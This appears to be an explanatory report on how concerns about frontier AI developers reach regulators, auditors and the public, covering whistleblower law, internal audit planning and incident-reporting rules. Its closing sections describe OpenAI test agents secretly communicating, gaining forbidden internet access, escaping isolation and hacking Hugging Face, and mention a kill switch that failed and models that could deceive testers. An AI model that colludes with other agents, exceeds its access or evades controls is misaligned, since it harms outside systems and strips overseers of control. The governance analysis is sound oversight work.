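The second letter went to the SEC and became public in July. It alleged that OpenAI's contracts could penalise workers who took concerns to federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. It also alleged that staff needed permission before contacting the authorities. The letter asked the SEC to investigate, obtain every such agreement, impose penalties and tell employees their rights. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

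The Decoder's *Whistleblowers urge swift SEC action against OpenAI's alleged employee silencing tactics* noted at the time that it was unclear whether the SEC would investigate. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders can infer little from its silence. The rule at issue bars contracts that stop people from reporting to the SEC, so a review under it would cover OpenAI's contracts and not the safety of its models. Such a review could still make it easier for the next employee to speak.

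A more recent departure shows how much depends on what the person says. David Robinson, OpenAI's safety transparency lead, left after more than three years and explained why in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, which Tom's Hardware summarised in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. Robinson argued that OpenAI fixes safety problems only once they appear, which makes failures certain, and that AI companies should learn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. He thought he should have stayed to fight for a different approach, but said the pace inside the company made that nearly impossible.

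An investigator can't do much with the claim that a company's culture is broken. But Robinson also cited a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent, and a reviewer could ask for the logs and find out who designed the switch and when it was last tested. After the July attack, OpenAI had already promised to tighten controls on its agents and test them in more isolated environments. A sensible first step would be to check whether the switch failed before or after those changes.

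Warnings from insiders have reached public officials. In the weeks before October 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and colleagues from both parties urged Congress to regulate large AI developers, citing recent incidents and insiders' warnings about the pace of development (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The result was a political request for legislation, which didn't require anyone to check what a particular insider had said.

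### From unnamed sources to a lawsuit by the state

Information from a journalist can reach an authority quickly, as it did after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disclosed the attack in July 2026. On 24 July Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had failed to notice it for about a week. Eleven days later the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of several states, citing the Reuters story among its sources. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that the coalition had grown to 15 states and that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into the whole industry.

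The attorneys general would probably have written to OpenAI without the story, since they already knew about the attack. But the week's delay gave them something more specific to ask about, and it shifted the question from one failed test environment to whether the company was monitoring its agents at all. Nothing obliged Reuters' sources to speak or the attorneys general to act on a news report.

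California went furthest, with Attorney General Bonta opening a formal investigation, serving a subpoena at the end of September and suing OpenAI on 16 November. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, so the investigation produced information that no journalist had. OpenAI says it has cooperated and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

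The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The treatment of staff is one part of the state's case about dangerous testing, but it is the main claim in Kim's lawsuit. The cases differ because an attorney general represents the public and doesn't need a dismissed employee as plaintiff.

OpenAI admitted after the attack that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. So at least some staff had identified a weakness that the company hadn't fixed, though the admission doesn't show when they noticed it or whom they told. A review that looked only at the attack would miss this, so reviewers should also ask who received the researchers' advice and who decided not to follow it.

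The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to contact it directly. A person who raised a concern at work and got no response can therefore take it to the office without going through several of the people who might otherwise stop it.

### The Midas Project's allegations

Advocacy groups can read safety frameworks closely and, unlike employees, don't risk their jobs by raising concerns. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own published framework, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

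OpenAI rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's safety framework required a model with this rating to have safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI seemed to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. Several outside critics thought the framework's wording was clear.

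The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. It hasn't announced any action on the allegation since. Its subpoena and lawsuit are about the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents, and the suit's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), so it would be wrong to present the lawsuit as the result of the Midas Project's complaint.

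We also can't conclude that the office ignored the complaint. In December 2024 it wrote to OpenAI about the company's plan to become a for-profit business, as part of what the office called an ongoing investigation. CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025) reported on the letter the following month, and the office still declined to discuss it. The office could also be investigating GPT-5.3-Codex without discussing it publicly, or a lawyer could have read the allegation and quickly set it aside.

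The Romanian business magazine Capital describes further allegations that the Midas Project made against OpenAI in September 2026, in *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. In May OpenAI had published a separate framework for complying with regulation. Under this framework, it rates each new model from one to three in four areas of risk, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach. According to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control separately.

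These later allegations would be easier to check than the first. To resolve the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, someone has to interpret a sentence whose meaning is open to dispute and judge how independently a model can work. The attorney general's staff could ask OpenAI for the missing ratings. If the ratings exist, the remaining question is whether OpenAI had to publish them.

OpenAI's restructuring has given advocates a clearer target, because the attorney general is responsible for protecting charitable assets. In April 2025, former employees and outside experts wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware asking them to block the plan, according to the Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. California was already investigating, so the letter added arguments to an existing review. The state eventually made a deal allowing the restructuring.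 In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 organisations, asked Bonta to revisit that deal, citing evidence from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The jury rejected Musk's claims that month, but the evidence was already available to people with different aims.

Even outsiders who complain publicly about an AI developer can face legal demands. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and Encode, which had helped draft SB 53. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said OpenAI demanded all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said it was looking for ties to Musk and to competitors as part of its dispute with him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Whatever the motive, an employee thinking of confiding in an advocacy group now has to consider that her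 messages may end up with her employer's lawyers.

### Outside evaluators who hear a concern

An evaluator who works inside a company talks to its staff every week and may well hear over lunch that an evaluation was skipped. She would understand why that mattered and could probably check whether it was true. But the company controls what she may do with the information.

Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, point out that California's legislators removed protections for outside evaluators from the bill at the last minute. A company can therefore use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator, the public, or even the company's own board. Ganz and Koch think this applies even when the evaluator fears imminent mass harm. In less extreme cases, she also has a commercial reason for caution, because the company decides whether to invite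 her back.

An employee who talks to someone at an outside organisation takes a risk. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed say the company told them that their contact with outside organisations was the reason. Whether or not their account is accurate, others who deal with METR will have noticed it. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

A contract could solve much of this by letting the evaluator report any suspected breach of the safety framework to the board committee, whether she found it herself or heard about it from staff, and by forbidding the company from asking who told her. Without such a clause, an evaluator who hears about the skipped evaluation may have to choose between keeping quiet and breaking her agreement.

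### When European law protects going public

AIWI, which Koch founded, surveyed staff at leading AI developers, and no respondent was confident that the government would understand a concern and act on it. Ganz and Koch suggest that some Americans may instead take their concerns to the European Union's AI Office, which has opened its own whistleblowing channel.

The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, but an employee's report doesn't oblige it to open a case. The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the office a formal alert about a model that seems to pose a serious risk. Outside experts have no recognised route like this in California.

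The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches, and the AI Act extends that protection to reports of breaches of the Act from August 2026. The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former employees. They may report inside the company or directly to an authority, and a report to an EU body such as the AI Office counts as a report to an authority.

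The directive protects someone who goes public only in certain circumstances:

- She has reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months (six in justified cases).
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
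- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority might be colluding with the company.

Some countries' press laws give sources more protection than the directive does. Under the directive, an employee who has told only her company can't rely on the first ground, however long the company ignores her.

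If the engineer worked in Paris and had been one of the newspaper's sources on day 21, she would have a weak claim to protection. She had told her manager but no authority, so the first ground wouldn't apply. She might argue that an untested model is an imminent danger, but without the evaluation she would struggle to show it. Her disclosure would also have to concern a breach of the AI Act, which mainly covers models that companies offer on the European market, and her colleagues' model may have been used only inside the company.

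Reporting to the AI Office on the first day would have been safer, because she wouldn't have had to wait three months or prove imminent danger. An engineer in San Francisco could send the same report, but if her Californian employer then dismissed her, she would probably have to rely on American law, since a European directive is of little use against that employer in a Californian court.

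## Scheduled internal audits and unplanned ones

Every route described so far depends on somebody speaking up, but internal auditors don't have to wait for that. They usually work to a plan that the board approved months earlier, so a lot depends on how they choose what goes into the plan and how easily they can change it.

### How auditors decide what to examine

The main rules for internal auditors are the *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), issued by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. They cover anyone who provides internal audit services, whether as an employee or under contract, but they aren't law. They took effect on 9 January 2025, according to the Chartered IIA, the association's British affiliate.

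The head of internal audit starts with a list of everything her team could examine, which auditors call the "audit universe". At an AI developer it might include the tests for dangerous abilities, the security of the model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and the way executives approve releases. She then scores each area for risk. The IIA's *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan*, an optional guide from 2025, describes several ways to do this. One of its examples rates every area from 1 to 5 on six factors and combines them like this:

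*impact* = 0.5 × possible loss + 0.5 × strategic risk

*likelihood* = 0.35 × weakness of controls + 0.35 × complexity + 0.2 × time since the last review + 0.1 × management's concern

*total risk* = *impact* + *likelihood*

The total runs from 2 to 10, and anything from 6.6 to 8.5 counts as high.

Suppose the engineer's company scores its evaluations of models that only staff use. It gives them 5 for possible loss and 4 for strategic risk, so the impact score is 4.5. The controls look good (2), the work is complex (4), auditors reviewed it nine months ago (1) and its managers have no particular worries (2), so the likelihood score is 2.5. The total is 7.0, which counts as high risk. The guide suggests auditing high-risk areas at least once a year or every 12 to 18 months, and low-risk areas every 25 to 36 months or not at all. The company therefore schedules the next audit for nine months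 from now, 18 months after the last one.

Management's concern is an odd factor to include, because an area scores lower if its managers aren't worried about it. The engineer's manager, who did nothing about her warning, would presumably report no worries. The factor makes up only 10% of the likelihood score, so its effect is limited. The guide also encourages auditors to talk informally with employees at all levels, who may raise concerns they wouldn't mention in a formal meeting.

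Once the head of internal audit has the scores, she estimates how many hours each audit needs, discusses a draft plan with senior management and takes the plan to the board for approval.

### Changes, requests and suspected wrongdoing

Standard 9.4, which Port of Los Angeles' *Global Standards* reproduces, requires the head of internal audit to assess the organisation's risks at least once a year and to update the internal audit plan promptly when the organisation's business, risks, systems or culture change. The board must approve the plan and any significant changes to it.

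The guide leaves it to the head of internal audit, the board and senior management to agree in advance which changes are significant. An AI developer could use this agreement to settle which reviews can start without the board's approval. For example, if moving a whole audit needs approval but a ten-day inquiry doesn't, the head of internal audit can begin the inquiry on the day she hears about a problem.

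Directors and senior managers may ask for particular audits. Standard 9.4 requires the head of internal audit to draw on their views when assessing risks, and to tell them promptly if their demands conflict. It doesn't oblige her to accept every request, and the guide allows for plans that override even a board request, with an explanation. The guide gives other employees no comparable right to ask, but it describes whistleblower programmes as one of many places where auditors can learn about emerging risks.

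The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards Ethics and Professionalism Acknowledgement* also sets out auditors' duties when they find wrongdoing. They must follow the organisation's policies to report behaviour that conflicts with its ethical expectations, and they must report violations of the law to someone with the authority to act. They must also not leave findings out of their own reports.

These duties require auditors to report, but someone else may have to decide whether to investigate. Suppose an auditor checking computer security notices that a model has no evaluation record. If the evaluation was part of a safety framework that California law requires the company to follow, she has probably found a legal violation and must report it. If only an internal policy required it, her duty is less clear, because missing a test may be careless rather than unethical.

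### Schuett's case for internal audit

None of this helps a company without internal auditors. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that the leading AI developers should have them, and its 2024 version says that none seemed to. Schuett relied on public information, so he may have missed some. Google DeepMind, for instance, belongs to Alphabet, and listed companies of that size normally have internal auditors, though those auditors may never look at a model evaluation.

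His argument starts with the board, where most directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large the risks are, but the directors also need someone to tell them how far to trust her methods.

Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's evaluations might mislead its board. Staff may not test for some abilities. Laboratory results may not carry over to the real world. The people who test a model during training are often the people who built it, and they want to release it. Most tests look only at how a model behaves, so a model that could deceive its testers might pass.

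He sees a similar problem with safety frameworks. A developer may promise to pause if its protections are inadequate, but a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a strong reason to judge them adequate. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether the company is treating the process as a mere formality.

Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers, though he acknowledges that this isn't typically their role. Staff might trust auditors more than they trust managers, and sensitive information would stay inside the company. An engineer with a concern would also be reporting it to someone who could change the audit plan.

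He concedes that audits can delay releases, that senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. He thinks companies should plan for these problems and appoint auditors anyway. The lack of expertise is probably the most serious problem for now, because an auditor who can't tell a thorough evaluation from a perfunctory one will approve both. She needs less expertise to notice that an evaluation is missing, since she can do that by comparing two lists.

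The evidence that internal audits work comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link internal audits to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run companies may be more likely to employ good auditors, so these links don't show how much the auditors contributed.

### How quickly an audit goes out of date

Schuett left open how a developer should set up its internal audit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare the options. They distinguish three levels at which auditors can work:

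| Level | What auditors check | How fast findings go stale | Cost and disruption | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are accurate and safety filters work | Fast | High | Theft of the model |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in practice | Moderately | Medium | How dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Who makes decisions, on what information, and whether the company keeps its commitments | Slowly | Low | Technical controls that fail |

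Findings about a model become outdated fastest because attackers keep inventing ways around its safeguards and the developer keeps changing it. Logging and access controls change more slowly, and committees and reporting lines change slowest. Gomez and colleagues based these ratings on judgment and haven't measured how fast real findings become outdated, but the order is plausible.

The audits that need repeating most often are also the most expensive, which is inconvenient for anyone drawing up a yearly plan. Governance audits are cheap, but Gomez and colleagues warn companies against relying on them alone. They cite Equifax, a credit agency that had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents but failed to patch known weaknesses, which hackers used in 2017.

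The skipped evaluation is mostly a governance failure, because staff used a model without a check that the company had promised. An annual audit is not enough for this kind of failure, because a finding that everyone follows a rule will go out of date sooner than a finding that the rule is sound. A team could skip an evaluation in May, after auditors correctly reported in April that every model had been evaluated.

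Gomez and colleagues consider four ways of timing audits:

- **Annual audits** are the norm for high-risk areas in most industries. Staff can prepare for them, but in AI the findings may be out of date months before the next one.
- **Quarterly or half-yearly audits** are rare even in dangerous industries, because each one takes several weeks and a good deal of the audited team's time. They make most sense for repeated checks after a serious incident.
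- **Unplanned reviews** let auditors respond to something that the plan didn't foresee. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives the board less certainty than a full audit. It may also burden a team that is already busy dealing with an incident.
- **Continuous auditing** uses software to check controls all the time. It takes little of the audited team's time, but it is expensive to build, handles sensitive data and needs somebody to check the software.

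The engineer's case closely matches one of their examples of what should start an unplanned review: a deployment decision made without the required safety sign-off. Continuous auditing might have made her warning unnecessary. A program that checked every night whether each model available to staff had a completed evaluation would have flagged the new model within a day, unless somebody had falsely marked its evaluation "complete".

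Auditors' access to information matters as much as the timing of the audit. If they see only policies and organisation charts, they can confirm that the company requires an evaluation but not that anyone ran it. To check that it was run, they need interviews, internal records and test results. Gomez and colleagues worry most about giving auditors the model weights, because a thief could do enormous damage with them, but auditors can find a missing evaluation without the weights.

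### Reviews that developers have already promised

Some developers have accepted duties to check their own work. Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. As Gomez and colleagues describe commitment 8, a company that signs must assign and document responsibility for assessing how it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company may use employees or outsiders and doesn't have to call the work internal audit. On that description, a yearly review would seem to be enough, even if a complaint could not trigger it early. The internal team that the White House accord calls for could do the same work.

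In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also promises to review internally how it is implementing the policy "regularly", and to pay a third party about once a year to assess whether it kept the main procedural commitments. The policy sets no interval for the internal review, and a complaint doesn't start either review.

The outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For example, Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, and a reviewer could check the dates without asking whether the reports' conclusions are right. This limits the review, but it can still catch a skipped evaluation if the evaluation is among the "main" commitments and the reviewer doesn't rely on the company's summary.

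Outsiders have a harder time learning what these reviews find. When an outside expert reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports under the policy's full procedure, Anthropic asks the expert to publish the findings. The policy contains no similar commitment for the internal review or the procedural one. Anthropic has volunteered some results, including the late evaluations and weak testing methods it disclosed in 2024 from its first review of how well it had followed the policy. A company that publishes only when it chooses to may leave out the worse years, though admitting to a three-day delay suggests that Anthropic wasn't hiding every embarrassing lapse.

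In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence across the industry that outside checks examined whether developers follow their safety frameworks. Most checks covered particular models or computer security.

### What a stock-market listing adds

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of a developer listed on an American exchange to set up procedures for receiving and handling complaints about "accounting, internal accounting controls, or auditing matters". Employees must be able to raise such concerns confidentially and anonymously.

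The engineer's complaint wouldn't qualify, because "auditing" here refers to the company's accounts. Congress passed the Act to protect investors after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, but an unsafe model may hurt people who own no shares. If the company had told investors that it evaluated every model, the engineer might have evidence of a misleading statement, but the complaint would then be about what the company disclosed, not about the danger.

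The section also doesn't say which complaints the committee must investigate. Its value for safety is mostly indirect, since a company that must run an anonymous channel to its directors can easily let staff use it to raise other concerns.

US stock exchanges differ on whether listed companies must have an internal audit function. The New York Stock Exchange requires one, which companies may outsource, and gives newly listed companies a year to set it up. Its rule mentions risk management as well as financial controls, so auditors could review model safety, but nothing requires them to. Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia trade, proposed a similar rule in 2013 and withdrew it after companies objected.

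### A yearly plan with time in reserve

The IIA notes that heads of internal audit often set aside part of their time for requests that arrive after the board has approved the plan. It doesn't recommend what percentage to set aside.

Suppose the engineer's company has five auditors as well as the head of internal audit, who spends most of her time managing them. Each auditor has 2,080 paid hours a year. Holidays, sickness, training and meetings take up 480, which leaves 1,600 hours, or 200 days. The team therefore has 1,000 days to spend:

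| Work | Level | Quarter | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous hacking abilities | Model | 1 | 100 |
| Safety filters | Model | 2 | 100 |
| Security of model weights | System | 2 | 140 |
| Incident response | System | 3 | 80 |
| Release decisions | Governance | 3 | 80 |
| Evaluations of models that only staff use | Governance | 4 | 80 |
| Monitoring of how customers use models | System | 4 | 140 |
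| Following up earlier findings | All | All | 100 |
| Reserve for unplanned reviews | Any | Any | 180 |

The lengths of the first two audits and the incident response audit come from a sample plan by Gomez and colleagues. The other figures are invented.

The reserve of 180 days would cover ten one-day checks of records, five ten-day inquiries and three rapid reviews that each occupy one auditor for eight weeks. If the company needs an average of three rapid reviews a year, and the problems that prompt them arise independently of one another, it will need more than three in about one year out of three (35%). With enough time for five, it would run short in only about one year out of twelve.

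Two more rapid reviews would take another 80 days, so the company would have to drop a scheduled audit, such as the one of release decisions. If most unplanned reviews turn up nothing, the auditors would do better to keep the scheduled audit. In a year with few unplanned reviews, they can spend the unused reserve days on the next areas in the ranking, which the guide suggests listing for the board anyway.

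### A complaint about an area due for audit in nine months

Suppose that in early January, just after the board approves this plan, the engineer tells the head of internal audit about the skipped evaluation. The audit of models that only staff use doesn't start until October.

The head of internal audit might first update the risk score. Even if she changes the controls rating from 2 to 5, the worst possible, the total rises only from 7.0 to 8.05. The area was already high-risk, so the new score gives her no clear reason to move the audit. The scoring system ranks broad areas, so it isn't much use for judging an allegation about one model.

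She could wait until the October audit, but it might miss the problem. If the auditors examine a random ten of the company's 40 internal models, they have a one-in-four chance of including this one. The company may also have replaced the model by then. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major new models appear about every 110 days. It may also have deleted the evidence. The sample audit report by Gomez and colleagues includes a finding that a company had deleted important data under its normal retention rules before anyone investigated.

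A better choice is to use the reserve. One auditor spends a day asking for the test output. If it doesn't exist, she spends ten more working days finding out who gave staff access to the model, who knew that the evaluation was missing and whether other models lack one. She should finish in a little over two weeks, before the newspaper story on day 21, and the reserve will still have 169 days. The October audit goes ahead, with this model added to the sample and an extra check on whether the company's changes have worked. If the inquiry finds that several teams have skipped evaluations, the head of internal audit can ask the board to bring the whole October audit forward, which would probably delay the audit of hacking abilities.

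In May 2002, auditors at WorldCom started a planned audit of capital spending early, after a colleague sent them a newspaper article about a former employee who had questioned how the company recorded its spending. The chief financial officer asked them to postpone the audit until later in the year. They carried on, and within weeks WorldCom admitted that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments.

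## Incidents and risk thresholds that start a review by themselves

An automatic trigger is a rule that requires someone to report or review when a stated event occurs, such as a break-in or a test score above a limit, even if nobody has made an accusation. WorldCom's auditors, by contrast, chose to start their audit early because of a newspaper article, and no rule required them to.

An incident or a crossed risk threshold can create a duty to notify, to reassess or to review the safety programme. Notifying means telling somebody, usually a public authority, what happened. Reassessing means testing or analysing a model again. Reviewing the programme means finding out whether the company's own rules and controls failed, and why. If a model escaped from a test environment and staff took a week to notice, the company could notify the authorities and retest the model without asking why staff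 took so long. Most of the rules below require only notification or reassessment.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, makes frontier developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gets at a model's weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury.
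- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

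The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public. The law doesn't specify what these reviews should cover. It also doesn't expressly require the developer to retest the model or examine its own programme after an incident, though large developers must review their frameworks once a year. But a large developer's framework must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents, so a company that promises a full review after one would break the law by skipping it.

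New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. It doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, but the state has already opened its portal for developers. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its decision. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

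Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law's time limits are also 72 hours, and 24 hours for imminent danger.

### What the European Code adds

The EU's Code of Practice goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta declined. As published in July 2025, it sets the deadline for a first report to the AI Office by the type of harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved,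 and a final report within 60 days after that.

The Code also requires a company to review its safety programme by assessing its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses, which may involve "similar models", so a near miss at a competitor could trigger an early assessment. The assessment must cover any cases in which the company didn't follow its framework, and the reasons. The company still decides whether the grounds are reasonable and whether the damage is material.

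### What the developers have promised

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis of a single model, between its regular risk reports, after either of two events. The first is the public release of a model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The second occurs when Anthropic determines that a model used only by its staff could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models it has already analysed. In that case, it must publish the analysis within 30 days.

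The 30 days run from the determination, not from the day staff start using the model, so a company that takes three months to make that determination hasn't missed the deadline. The next regular report partly covers this gap, because Anthropic has to explain in it how it decided to use such models internally since the last report, and whether those decisions still look reasonable.

Anthropic must also get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. The public version is significantly redacted if the redactions prevent readers from meaningfully judging whether Anthropic's conclusions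 are right. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors, can decide whether that is the case.

Requiring both conditions makes some sense, since outsiders can criticise a full report without special access. It also gives Anthropic a reason to publish more. But a heavily redacted report on a model just below the capability threshold would not trigger an outside review, even if the model is dangerous in other ways. In such cases the trust can request a review, which Anthropic must then carry out.

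The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies mainly on reassessment. It covers new frontier models for release, as well as agents that only staff use if they substantially advance what AI can do. A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model can also require a new assessment. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "alert thresholds" on its tests below the level of real danger, and a model that reaches one gets a closer analysis. If the company finds an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it "aims" to tell the authorities.

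OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a much faster trigger that the company has since added. Monitoring software alerts researchers and security engineers when a model does something misaligned or dangerous. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

| Rule | Event | What must follow | Time limit |
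|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Notification | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Notification | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| EU Code | Serious incident | Notification | 2 to 15 days |
| EU Code | Framework, or adherence to it, materially undermined | Programme review | None fixed, but at least yearly |
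| Anthropic | Internal model judged to pose much greater risks | Published analysis of the model | 30 days from the judgment |
| Anthropic | Highly capable model and significantly redacted report | Outside review of the report | Reviewers have 30 days to comment |
| OpenAI | Severe monitoring alert | Pause | 30 minutes |

### The review of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of the agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

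A security incident started the review without any employee having to accuse anyone. On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, and staff began to investigate. The next day they connected it to an intrusion that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. KQED reported that Hugging Face had by then detected and stopped the intrusion itself. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) made its involvement public. It soon promised a thorough review with outside advisers, which the board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee.

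Earlier signs had led to much less. In late May an internal team saw an agent posting messages for other agents and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal system, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the system, and testing resumed. But the leaders of that response didn't know about the agents' messages or what they meant. By 8 July the agents were communicating again, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

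The outage started an inquiry without anyone having to make an accusation, but the inquiry treated the problem as a broken and insecure system. Nobody in charge asked why the agents were behaving this way. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI's staff reconstructed the events, and CrowdStrike, a security company, helped to check key findings. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, looked at how the agents had behaved. They could read more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had shared, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They spent six days in total at OpenAI, which invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

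This was unusually good access, but OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on its own systems, its investigation process and its planned fixes. It could also remove non-public information from the outsiders' report, but not the general scope and terms of their work. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It also admits that concern about whether companies would invite outsiders in future affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing.

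The outsiders could therefore assess the models but not the programme. Only OpenAI could establish why the warning from May never reached the people handling the July outage, and in late August it said it was still reviewing this.

The public eventually learned a good deal. In July, people at other AI companies pressed for details, but OpenAI gave no date for releasing them, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published their 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

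OpenAI also locked away the main model involved, paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires software to monitor the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. That software existed in July but wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. KJZZ reported in October that OpenAI was still checking its agents' past activity and notifying organisations whose systems they had affected.

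### Why California's trigger did not fire

OpenAI may not have had to report any of this to California. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

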